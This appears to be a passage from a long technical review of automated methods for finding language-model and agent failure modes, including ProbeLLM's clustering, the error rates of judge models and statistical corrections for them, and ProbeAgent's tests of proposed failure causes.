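| B | How many meters does a stone fall in three seconds? | leaves out the factor of ½ in the formula |
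| C | How many feet of fabric does a three-meter curtain need? | converts meters to feet wrongly |

Sorting by topic groups A with B, which suggests that the model is weak at the physics of falling objects. A developer would learn more from seeing A grouped with C.

ProbeLLM therefore has GPT-5.2 describe each error by comparing the target's answer with the reference answer. It joins this description to the question and turns the result into a vector, so failures are close together if both their questions and their mistakes are similar. Because the vector also reflects the question, A and C could end up apart if the difference between stones and curtains outweighs the shared mistake.

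Some outside evidence suggests that clustering by topic alone works badly. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) clustered 1,253 benchmark tasks that at least one leading model had failed. The clustering program could not place 45.2% of the tasks in any cluster when the vectors represented only the text of each task. That share fell to 3.0% when the vectors also recorded which of 18 models had failed each task and gave this record nine times the weight of the text.

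The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because all the leading models had failed 836 of the 1,253 tasks, so many tasks had similar records to begin with. Some of the clusters also combine exam questions with programming problems, which may have little in common except being hard for the same models. Saban's method avoids sorting by topic, but it doesn't use any information about the mistakes themselves.

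### From a cluster to a description

ProbeLLM groups its vectors with HDBSCAN, a clustering program that looks for dense regions and leaves isolated points unassigned. A language model then writes a description of each cluster from three kinds of evidence:

1. A few central failures, such as the three closest to the middle of the cluster, show the typical mistake.
2. Boundary failures, from the edge of the cluster, show how far the pattern extends.
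3. For each boundary failure, the most similar question that the target answered correctly shows where the pattern stops.

Suppose the central failures all involve converting meters to feet. A language model given only these might describe the target as bad at converting units. If a boundary failure involves converting kilometers to miles, and the nearest success involves converting kilometers to meters, a better description is that the target has trouble converting between metric and imperial units.

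One failure mode that Huang and colleagues report involves arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. The model makes a small slip in one step, such as rotating the bits one place too many, and the error carries through to the final value. When the model then checks its result, the check contradicts its earlier steps. This description is much more useful to a developer than the label "low-level arithmetic".

Another published failure mode is less convincing because its description combines two mistakes that need different corrections. Asked to design a library database, the model stored authors in the table of books as well as in a separate table, so the two could disagree. It also wrote data rules that most database systems would reject. The description's explanation for both is that the model copied familiar templates without checking the details. This may be right, but it is a guess by the language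 model that wrote the description. Such descriptions are best treated as candidate failure modes until someone tests them on new questions.

### Results for twelve models

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, starting from five benchmarks: MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MBPP (short Python problems), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Each model got 100 generated tests per benchmark, 500 in total.

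Averaged over the five benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8b failed 80% of its tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 42%, and GPT-oss-20b failed 37%. The search moves toward questions that the model is likely to fail, so these figures are not ordinary scores. Going deeper into the tree raised the failure rate on four of the five benchmarks. The split of tests between the trees varied widely; for Ministral-14b, the broad tree's share ranged from 37% to 82% depending on the benchmark. The split showed no fixed relationship to the failure rate.

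The results also depend on which model writes the questions. On four of the benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of the tests written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which yielded 6 clusters, and 56% of those written by Llama-3.3-70b, which yielded 11. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that ProbeLLM benefits from stronger question writers, but Llama-3.3-70b is the weaker of the two models. It may have written more faulty tests, although a human audit found most of ProbeLLM's tests sound.

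Models that failed more tests also had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.864 across the target models. The researchers conclude that the number of clusters is a meaningful sign of how varied a model's failures are. But every model got the same number of tests, so a model that fails twice as often gives the clustering program twice as many failures to group. Across OpenAI's models, the number of clusters fell from 16 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 5 for GPT-5.2. With 100 tests on each of four benchmarks, GPT-3.5-turbo had about one cluster per 19 failures and GPT-5.2 had about one per 23. Most of the drop therefore seems to reflect fewer failures rather than a narrower range of them.

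### More weaknesses or finer splitting?

The main argument for ProbeLLM over static benchmarks is that it finds more clusters. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failures on the original benchmarks formed 2 clusters, while ProbeLLM's formed 11. Multiplying the number of clusters by their average size gives the number of failures in them:

| Target model | Static benchmarks: clusters | Failures in them | ProbeLLM: clusters | Failures in them |
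|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 228 | 11 | 149 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 121 | 10 | 108 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 4 | 241 | 19 | 239 |
| Ministral-14b | 6 | 150 | 18 | 191 |

The total numbers of failures are fairly similar, so ProbeLLM didn't get more clusters just by collecting more failures. For Claude, it got five times as many clusters from about two thirds as many failures. Huang and colleagues cite the smaller size of ProbeLLM's clusters as evidence of finer and more varied failure modes, but this adds little to the evidence from the higher count, because dividing a similar total into more clusters makes them smaller on average.

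Two large clusters may well contain several distinct weaknesses. A cluster of 114 failures, the average size for Claude on the static benchmarks, is unlikely to have a single cause. The 11 smaller clusters could describe the same model much better. They could also be partly a product of the search, because the narrow tree generates variants of one question, which naturally form a small, dense cluster.

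In an example from ProbeLLM's *Core Concepts* documentation page, the target wrongly gives London as the capital of France, and the narrow search then tests three rewordings of the question, such as "Name the capital city of France". If the target fails all three, one missing fact has produced four failures. A tester should therefore count how many separate starting questions each cluster contains.

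The number of groups also depends on the grouping rule. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which extends the method to agents, sorted the same 961 failures into 505 groups with a rule that limited how different the members of a group could be, and into 23 without it. Neither number is the true count of weaknesses. Without the rule, 650 failures ended up in one group and the descriptions became less accurate. With a stricter version of the rule, only 38 of 665 groups contained more than one failure, so most groups showed no recurring pattern.

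For ProbeLLM, Huang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of clustering settings on four models. They took every pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination and calculated how often the pair stayed together under the others. The averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. They consider this stable, though at 0.55 a pair stays together only a little over half the time on average. The results suggest a stable core, but they don't show whether Claude's failures would still form 11 clusters under different settings.

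A simpler problem with counting clusters of failures is that the count leaves out the successes. Llama-3.1-8b failed 80% of its tests. If 15 of the tests involved unit conversion and the model failed 12 of them, the 12 failures could form a cluster of about average size, but the model would be no worse at unit conversion than at everything else. The failure mode might still be worth fixing, but it would not be a specific weakness. ProbeLLM's trees also store the questions that the target answered correctly, so a tester can count the successes that fit a failure mode's description and calculate a failure rate.

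### What the overlap analysis settles

Huang and colleagues also checked whether ProbeLLM had found only the failures that static benchmarks already expose. They mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources, clustered them together, and counted the clusters with failures from both. Only a small fraction of the clusters were mixed, and many contained only ProbeLLM's failures.

Using equal numbers prevents the larger collection from dominating, so this is fairer than comparing raw counts. It is good evidence that ProbeLLM's failures differ from the benchmarks' failures in some way, but the difference may not be in the model's weaknesses. The vectors include the question's text, and the broad tree is designed to produce unfamiliar topics. A wrong unit conversion in an astrophysics question could therefore land in a new cluster even if the static benchmarks had already exposed the same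 mistake in school physics. A difference in style between generated questions and exam questions could have a similar effect.

A useful control would be to run ProbeLLM twice on the same model, with different starting questions, and pool the failures from the two runs. If those runs also shared few clusters, the low overlap with static benchmarks would be very weak evidence of new weaknesses. A more direct test is to take the description of a cluster found only by ProbeLLM, look for items in the static benchmark that fit it, and see whether the model fails them too. If it does, the benchmark already contained evidence of the weakness and the clustering missed it. If no items fit the description, ProbeLLM has found a gap in the benchmark's coverage.

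### AutoDetect, PAIR and the noise rate

With Llama-3.1-8b as the target and GPT-5.2 as the question writer, ProbeLLM produced a higher share of failures than two earlier methods from every starting benchmark:

| Starting benchmark | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| MBPP | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| MMLU | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE | 38% | 44% | 71% |
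| TruthfulQA | 56% | 40% | 78% |

The comparison used simplified versions of AutoDetect and PAIR. AutoDetect wrote three questions per topic instead of its usual sequence of ten, and ran for at most three rounds, including the round of original benchmark questions. PAIR revised a question only if the target model had already done badly on it, and stopped once the model answered well, where it would normally continue.

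The methods also defined failure differently. AutoDetect counted scores of 1 or 2 out of 5, PAIR counted scores below 5 out of 10, and ProbeLLM counted answers judged wrong. Huang and colleagues say that the methods have different goals and that the comparison is only a point of reference. The comparison shows that ProbeLLM is good at producing failures, but not how much better it is than the original AutoDetect.

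They also compare the methods by "noise rate", which the paper's appendix defines as the share of discovered test cases that HDBSCAN leaves outside every cluster, not the share of faulty tests, as the name might suggest. For Llama-3.1-8b, the noise rate was 60.9% with AutoDetect, 77.2% with PAIR and 37.0% with ProbeLLM. ProbeLLM's figure fits the other results, because 63% of about 400 failures is 252, close to the 239 in the clusters.

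A failure that counts as noise can still be genuine, and it may be the first sign of a serious weakness that the search hasn't followed up. Huang and colleagues nevertheless interpret AutoDetect's high noise rate as a sign of spurious discoveries. ProbeLLM's lower rate is probably due in part to its narrow tree, since a method that writes several variants of one question will leave fewer isolated failures. Even so, its noise rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 50.5%, so anyone who read only the 11 descriptions would miss about half of the failures.

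### Cost and the need for checkable answers

With GPT-5.2 writing the questions, a test cost 5 to 10 cents on average, depending on the benchmark and the tree. All 500 tests for one model cost less than $50, not counting the final grouping. At that price, a tester can afford a second run to see which clusters reappear.

ProbeLLM writes only questions that have a definite answer, so the judge model just has to check whether two answers agree, which is much easier than deciding whether a response is good. The question writer can also use code and web search, so it doesn't need more knowledge than the target, whereas in AutoDetect it largely did. GPT-5.2 itself failed 32% of the tests that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote for it.

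The restriction rules out many faults that users complain about, such as a tactless reply to a bereaved customer or an essay that wanders off its subject. The library database is a borderline case, because the reference answer is only one of many good designs. Huang and colleagues think the search could work for open-ended tasks with a suitably calibrated judge, but leave this to future work. Until then, a tester could search for failures in the checkable parts of such a task, such as a wrong name or date in the reply to the customer.

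## Telling a model's failure from a faulty test

In one coding failure that Cheng and colleagues publish, the question asks for a Python function that turns a set into a list while keeping the elements in their original order. No function can do this, because Python sets don't keep their elements in order. Claude-3-sonnet wrote one anyway and showed an output that Python wouldn't produce. The model should have pointed out the problem, but its mistake is poor evidence that it can't handle sets.

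A generated test can have an unclear or impossible question, a wrong reference answer, or a judge that gives the wrong verdict. Any of these faults can look like a failure of the target model. Human-written benchmarks contain faulty items too, but often nobody reads a generated question before the model answers it.

### What human audits found

Cheng and colleagues hired three annotators to check 150 of AutoDetect's results, 50 from each task:

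| What the annotators checked | Positive answers | Agreement between annotators (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the question reasonable? | 98.0% | 0.493 |
| Is GPT-4's verdict on the response right? | 88.7% | 0.472 |
| Is the reference answer correct? | 87.3% | 0.439 |

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so these values are moderate. A kappa of 0.472 implies that any two annotators disagreed about GPT-4's verdict on roughly 11% of the samples. Some of the 11.3% of verdicts the annotators rejected were therefore probably hard cases rather than clear mistakes. The wrong verdicts and the wrong references may also overlap, because a wrong reference can cause a wrong verdict, so adding the two error rates could count some samples twice.

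For ProbeLLM, Huang and colleagues had five annotators check samples from both search trees. The annotators rated 93.6% of the questions as answerable, 96.4% as unambiguous and 93.6% of the reference answers as correct. They agreed with every verdict they checked from the judge model, but the paper doesn't report how many they checked. If they checked 50, a true error rate of up to 7% for the judge would still fit the result. The annotators also saw the reference answer when they checked the verdict, so a wrong reference could have misled them and the judge in the same way.

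Between 6.4% and 16.4% of ProbeLLM's tests had at least one fault, depending on how much the faults overlap. A model nearly always fails a test whose reference answer is wrong, because even a correct response won't match that answer. GPT-oss-20b failed 37% of its tests, so wrong references alone could account for up to 17% of its failures. Llama-3.1-8b failed 80%, so they could account for at most 8% of its failures.

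The annotators were four doctoral students and an undergraduate, all in computer science. They saw the evidence behind each reference answer, but some of the tests were well outside their field. One of GPT-5.2's clusters, for example, was about hyperfine splitting, a detail of the spectra that chemists use to study molecules with unpaired electrons.

To check ProbeLLM's clusters, the same annotators looked at sets of five failures, four from one cluster and one from another. They picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They rated the descriptions of the failure modes 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness to the examples. This is good evidence that the failures in a cluster have something in common, but it could be their topic or a fault in the tests.

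### How many of the reported failures are false

AutoDetect's audit makes it possible to estimate how many of its reported failures are false. Suppose the judge is wrong 11.3% of the time, both when the target's answer is correct and when it is wrong. With an error rate e, the observed failure rate is

observed = true × (1 − e) + (1 − true) × e

which gives

true = (observed − e) / (1 − 2e)

Claude-3-sonnet's average observed failure rate was 31%, which corresponds to a true rate of 0.197/0.774, or about 25%. In 1,000 tests, the model would really fail about 255, and the judge would catch 226 of those. The judge would also wrongly fail 84 of the 745 correct answers, so 84 of the 310 reported failures, or 27%, would be false.

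The same calculation for other observed rates gives this:

| Observed failure rate | True failure rate | Real failures reported (per 1,000 tests) | False failures reported (per 1,000 tests) | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 443 | 57 | 11% |
| 31% | 25% | 226 | 84 | 27% |
| 20% | 11% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 15% | 5% | 42 | 108 | 72% |

As the target model improves, it fails less often, but the judge wrongly rejects slightly more of its answers because more of them are correct. A method that works well on a weak model may therefore produce mostly false alarms on a strong one, unless the tests and the judge also improve.

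The 11.3% comes from about 17 disagreements, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 7% to 17%. For an observed rate of 31%, the share of false reports could therefore be from about 17% to 44%, even if the judge errs equally in both directions.

That assumption can't hold everywhere. Llama3-70b failed only 10.2% of its instruction-following questions, which the formula would convert to a negative failure rate, so GPT-4 must have wrongly rejected fewer than 11.3% of the correct answers there. The share of Claude-3-sonnet's reported failures that are false would range from zero, if all of GPT-4's errors were missed failures, to 36%, if they were all wrong rejections.

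In practice, a judge model can make one kind of error far more often than the other. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge model with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and reports 88.3% agreement, almost the same as in AutoDetect's audit. But the judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers, often because they were less specific than the official answer, and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. The failure rate was therefore 37.9% according to the judge and 28.0% according to the human raters. The formula for equal errors would have given 34%. Anyone who publishes an agreement rate should also publish the rate of each kind of error.

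### Checking answers with code and web searches

Running code can prevent many wrong reference answers. In ProbeLLM, if the question writer's code crashes, the writer receives the error message and gets up to three more attempts before the system discards the test. But code can run without crashing and still produce a wrong reference answer, for example by calculating simple interest when the question is about compound interest.

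Tests of programming ability have the same problem, because somebody has to decide what the correct output is. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh et al., 2026) found that when Gemma, a small Google model, wrote tests for one coding benchmark, only 35–51% of them were valid. The paper also warns against basing tests on the code under test, since such tests treat the code's bugs as correct behavior.

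Their own system, ConVerTest, works from the problem description. A language model writes several tests and several solutions, and the system runs every solution on every test. Solutions that pass exactly the same tests form a group, and each group gets a score:

score = tests passed × √(number of solutions in the group)

In ConVerTest, three solutions that all pass the same eight tests score 13.9, which beats a single solution that passes ten. The system then discards every test that the winning group fails. Together with the other steps, this improved the share of valid tests by up to 39%. The method can't catch a misunderstanding that most of the solutions and tests share, which is likely when one model writes them all.

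Web searches help with facts that no program can calculate, and they provide a source that a person can check. But the source may be wrong or out of date, and the model may misread it. ProbeLLM used both code and web searches, and its annotators still didn't accept 6.4% of the reference answers.

### Asking several judges

Taking a majority vote among several judge models seems like an obvious way to reduce errors, but it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label for each item was the majority view of 100 people. The design effect for items that share a source applies to judges too, so k judges are worth this many independent votes:

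effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel was right on 77.7% and its best member on 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

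Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about, and the judges had no reference answer. Judges would probably make fewer mistakes when comparing two numbers. Still, agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it seems. A second judge is probably most useful for finding the tests where the judges disagree, which a person should read first.

### Using human labels to correct the failure rate

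A tester who knows both of the judge's error rates can correct the observed failure rate without assuming that they are equal. Let a be the share of real failures that the judge reports, and b the share of correct answers that it wrongly reports as failures. Then

true = (observed − b) / (a − b)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for judge models. To estimate a and b, people label a sample of answers and compare their labels with the judge's.

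For the legal judge, a is 0.968 and b is 0.15. If the judge reported failures on 25% of another model's answers, that model's true failure rate would be 0.10/0.818, or about 12%, and more than half of the reported failures would be false.

The correction is unstable when the judge is poor, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, a change of one point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 2.5 points. Using the same a and b for a new model also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. A stronger model's wrong answers may be more convincing, and the judge would then miss more of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, describes a similar assumption as plausible but untested.

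It is safer to label some of the target model's own answers. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses the labels to correct the judge's result on all the tests:

estimate = human failure rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all tests − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ is close to 1 for a good judge and close to 0 for a useless one. Suppose people label 100 of 500 tests and find 20 failures. The judge marks 27 of the same 100 tests as failures, and 31% of all 500. With λ = 1, the estimated failure rate is 20% + (31% − 27%), or 24%.

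The sample has to be random. Arawjo advises labeling at least 30 tests for each model or other condition, and adjusting the judge's instructions on separate data. The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In a simulated comparison of two equally good conditions, a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a false difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

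The judge's verdicts make the human labels go further. If ρ is the correlation between the two, n human labels out of N tests are worth

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

labels. With AutoDetect's error rate of 11.3% in both directions, ρ² is about 0.53 when the observed failure rate is 31%, so 100 labels out of 500 tests are worth 174. At an observed rate of 15%, ρ² drops to 0.21 and the same 100 labels are worth only 121. Arawjo considers a judge not worth using when ρ² is below 0.2, so a judge that is useful for testing a weak model may be almost useless for a strong one.

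None of these corrections identifies which reported failures are false. Before claiming a particular weakness, a tester should have someone read all the failures that support it, preferably someone who knows the subject. This is usually feasible, since ProbeLLM's clusters averaged only 11 to 14 failures. Reading them can't reveal failures the judge missed, so the tester should also check a random sample of the answers the judge accepted.

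### When the target is as good as its examiner

AutoDetect depends on GPT-4 being better than the target. If it isn't, and the two disagree about an answer, the target may well be right.

In ProbeLLM, GPT-5.2 failed 46% of the tests written by Llama-3.3-70b and 32% of those written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. Gemini 2.5 Flash also failed more of Llama's tests. Huang and colleagues don't break down their audit by question writer, so faulty tests could explain some of the difference.

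Models used as judges have a similar limit. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), judges did reasonably well on exam questions from MMLU, but none exceeded 70% accuracy on graduate-level questions from GPQA, where guessing would get 50%. Current models are much better at such questions, but testers now also use harder ones.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A test that needs 200 human labels without the judge would still need at least 100 with it.

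The examiner can get around the limit if it has an advantage the target lacks, such as AutoBencher's source articles or ProbeLLM's tools. Building a question around a known answer can also be easier than solving the question. But these advantages exist mainly for questions with checkable answers, and a target that can run code and search the web in normal use will have most of them too.

### Judges that favor their own answers

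Using the target model as its own judge causes another problem, because models tend to prefer their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found this in every judge on a panel that ranked answers to medical questions. Even the two Qwen judges, whose answers were the weakest, ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. The size of the effect depended on whether it was measured with rankings or scores. Terra, a GPT model, ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors, but its bias was the most negative of all when measured with scores.

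Some apparent self-preference is bad judging. A model that got a hard question wrong will often miss the mistake in another model's answer too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similar wrong answer from an equally capable model. If the judge prefers its own wrong answer 60% of the time and the other model's 55% of the time, only the 5-point difference is a sign of self-preference. The distinction matters less to a tester, because the judge misses the failure in both cases.

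Judging a model with another from the same developer may still bias the results. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges also favor other models from their own family, and models that behave like them.

The bias can also come from the questions. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied models that write translation tests and then judge the results. Models gained an advantage from both writing the tests and judging the results, and the two together were enough for each model to rank itself first. The four models in Yoa and colleagues' protocol had no such advantage on their own problem sets, perhaps because the protocol kept making problems harder until the model that wrote them failed.

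In a search for weaknesses, the main danger is that the judge has the same weakness as the target and accepts its wrong answers. A reference answer from code or a reliable source probably makes this much less likely. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge even when it was also the target, and their main safeguard against self-preference is the reference answers.

### Why the failure rate in use is different

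Even with perfect tests and a perfect judge, the failure rate from a search doesn't measure how often the model fails its users, because the search looks for difficult questions and the rate depends on how well it finds them. Llama2-7b failed from 20% to 73% of its instruction-following questions, depending on the search method. When Huang and colleagues ran PAIR on HellaSwag, the error rate over all of PAIR's questions was 35%, but PAIR's final success rate at making the target model fail was 99%.

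Suppose a model fails 40% of requests that involve dates and 2% of all others. If 5% of users' requests involve dates, the failure rate in use is

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%

If a search finds the weakness and uses 80% of its tests on date questions, the measured failure rate will be 32.4%. The tester can't simply adjust for the share of date questions afterwards, because the search also picks unusually hard ones.

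To estimate the failure rate in use, the tester needs a random sample of real requests, taken with the users' permission and without regard to how well the model did. If reviewers check 1,000 of the model's responses and find 39 failures, the 95% Wilson interval is 2.9% to 5.3%. The result applies to the users and period sampled. If users have stopped asking the model about dates because it kept getting them wrong, the rate will make the model look more reliable than it is.

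A simple random sample of 1,000 requests would include only about 50 date requests. A tester who already suspects a weakness with dates would do better to sample 300 date requests and 700 others at random, then weight the two failure rates by 5% and 95%, as in the calculation above. This reduces the standard error from 6.9 to 2.8 points for the date failure rate, and from 0.61 to 0.52 points for the overall rate.

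Human checking matters even more here because failures in use are usually rarer than in a search. If the true failure rate were 3.9% and a judge erred in both directions at AutoDetect's rate of 11.3%, it would report a failure rate of about 14%, and three quarters of the failures it reported would be false. A judge can also report too few failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that judges for AI agents that handle customers' transactions recognized only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. A judge that caught a fifth of all failures and raised no false alarms would report a rate of 0.8% when the true rate was 3.9%. Even a reported rate of zero would be weak evidence of reliability if the judge can't recognize the kind of failure that users are running into.

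## Diagnosing agents by testing a proposed cause

When a model works as an agent, a program called the harness carries out the actions the model proposes, such as running a command, and returns the results. The harness also controls how much of the earlier work the model sees and when the run ends. The full record of actions and results is called the trajectory.

Suppose an agent has to add up a company's sales and save the total in a report, but the run ends without a report. The calculation may have been too hard for the agent. It may have worked out the total but never tried to save it, or tried and gotten an error. Or the harness may have ended the run one step too early. A checker that looks for the report records the same failure in every case, but each case needs a different fix.

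### Reading transcripts: the Harbor-Index audit

The obvious way to find the cause is to read the trajectory. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* for 6,028 runs on hard tasks from 45 benchmarks. The agents used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its developer's harness and in a neutral one, Terminus-2.

To find out which types of failure occur, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 describe the cause of each failure in a sample of runs, then grouped the descriptions and wrote definitions. Two panels of annotators labeled about 200 runs. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labeled the full set. These are the six types on which the judge agreed reasonably well with people, with the range across the six combinations of model and harness:

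| Failure type | What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong factual answer | the agent gave a short answer that was wrong | 23.2–27.3% |
| Algorithmic bug | its code ran but had a specific defect, such as an off-by-one error | 15.3–22.5% |
| Hidden-test regression | its code passed the tests supplied with the task but failed the hidden ones | 4.9–10.0% |
| Environment block | the agent lacked a file, tool or connection that it needed | 2.9–9.3% |
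| Silent deliverable | the agent treated the task as finished without producing the required file or answer | 1.4–7.3% |
| Syntax error | its code did not parse or compile | 0.6–1.4% |

The two panels agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.66. The judge's kappa with the human labels was 0.51, and it might be lower on new runs because the researchers rewrote the definitions over 14 rounds to improve the judge's agreement with the same labeled runs.

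The missing report could fall under either of two failure types. If the agent declares the task finished and there is no file, the run is a "silent deliverable". If its last message is "I'll now write the file" and nothing follows, the run is "plan over implementation". The judge was particularly bad at recognizing some types, including the second of these, for which its kappa was below 0.5. The researchers therefore reported that type only in a group with other failures, so the audit can't show how often each of the two leads to a missing file.

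Some of the failures may be caused by broken tasks rather than by the agent. When people reviewed the hardest candidate tasks for a new benchmark, they rejected about a third as broken. In one, the agent ran for 270 steps and 36 hours, waiting for a simulated event that never came.

### Labels that don't identify a cause

Other researchers have drawn up similar lists. MAST, one of the best known, covers teams of agents. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarizes it as 14 failure modes in three categories: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) draws on 27 papers to define six broader clusters of failures, including wrong tool use, planning failures, and decline over long tasks.

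How well annotators agree depends on what they label. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), experts agreed more easily on visible faults, such as code that contradicts the final report, than on faults in the agent's judgment. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two AI annotators labeled failure modes with kappas from 0.23 to 0.64, depending on the task. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports much higher agreement, 0.78 to 0.94, for failed coding runs, but both of its human annotators started from labels drafted by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably raised their agreement.

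Even when everyone agrees on a label, the behavior it describes may be harmless. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Someone who read only the failed runs might have blamed the repetition. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) guards against this mistake by also labeling 500 successful runs, using a prompt that doesn't reveal how each run ended.

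A more precise approach is to look for the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a dataset for this task called Who&When. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked by hand the critical step in another 170 failed runs. This is still hard for models. The best version of *FALAT* (2026) identified the exact step in 46.0% of the runs in one set and 29.1% in another.

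The human labels are also doubtful. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake, so there was no single decisive step. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labeled step. In some datasets, the labels are too easy to guess. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 88% and 96% of the time on two sets of customer service runs.

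### How ProbeAgent tests an explanation

ProbeAgent, which Huang and colleagues published in November 2026, treats the explanation of a failure as a guess and tests it on new tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol builds the tasks, reviews them and explains the failures. In the missing-report example, the method works like this:

1. **Build a test.** The system starts from a benchmark task that the target agent has failed. It builds a new version with a different setting or different practical demands, but keeps the question and the required result. The test consists of instructions, a working environment, a reference solution and a program that checks the outcome. Here, the checker looks for a report with the right total.
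2. **Validate it.** The system runs the reference solution, which must pass, and an agent that does nothing, which must fail. It also inspects the checker's code for conditions that it can't examine. Finally, a separate reviewer, which can read the files but not change them, looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions.
3. **Explain the failure.** The target agent attempts the task. If it fails, a language model reads the trajectory and writes down the mistake, the point at which it happened, the condition that triggered it, and the correction. Here, the agent omitted the save after calculating the total. The trigger was that the task required a file, and the correction is to write it.
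4. **Build sibling tasks.** These keep the suspected trigger and change other things, such as the subject, the data, the tools or the file format. One sibling might ask the agent to query a database and save the result as JSON.
5. **Run the same agent on the siblings.** A judge model decides whether the same mistake has recurred. An omitted save counts, but a wrong total or a failed attempt to save does not.

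The verdict depends on the number of siblings, m, and the number in which the mistake recurs, r:

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| m is at least 3 and r/m is at least 2/3 | agent behavior |
| m is at least 3 and r/m is above 0 but below 2/3 | weak |
| m is at least 3 and r is 0 | task-specific |
| m is below 3 | unverified |

The original failure to save the file counts as agent behavior if the agent also doesn't save it in two of the three sibling tasks, and as specific to the original task if the agent saves it in all three.

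### Invalid tests that ran correctly

The reviewer in step 2 was essential. Over 1,451 rounds of building tests, the execution check rejected 349 candidates, and the reviewer then rejected 638, more than half of those that had passed.

The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. In the example, a checker that only looks for a file called report.txt would accept an empty one. The reference solution would pass this check and the agent that does nothing would fail it, so running them would not reveal the fault. In 323 rounds, the checker did not test the requested outcome, and in 255 it enforced a requirement missing from the instructions. Some rounds had several faults.

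The reviewer missed some problems, perhaps partly because it was the same model as the builder. People examined 20 of the environments and found problems in six (95% Wilson interval: 15% to 52%). One had a wrong expected value, and the other five were ambiguous about the output format, such as when a checker required a particular spacing. An ambiguity doesn't always cause a failure, and in a classification of 940 recorded failures, only 1.9% were attributed to formatting and 3.1% to the harness.

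### What it found in 22 configurations

Huang and colleagues tested 22 configurations, which combined 15 models with seven harnesses. In 347 generated environments, they collected 1,244 explained failures. ProbeAgent then grouped the failures by cause, much as ProbeLLM does, and produced 536 descriptions of failure modes. These are some examples, with the number of failures behind each:

- In 11 failures, the agent left a generated or modified file outside the places where the task allowed changes, so the checker rejected its work.
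- In eight, the agent passed a customer on to a human and stopped there, omitting the closing actions that the task required.
- In five, the agent reached the point where it could start but kept planning the necessary call and never made it. The run ended with nothing created.
- In four, the task required a JSON file, but the agent carried on with its research until the run ended.

A report could be missing because the agent didn't act on its plans or because it didn't start writing in time. A developer might fix the first problem by making the agent act on its plans and the second by giving it a deadline for writing. In a set of 961 failures, 264 fell under "incomplete" in a fixed list of eight categories, and ProbeAgent spread those 264 across 163 groups.

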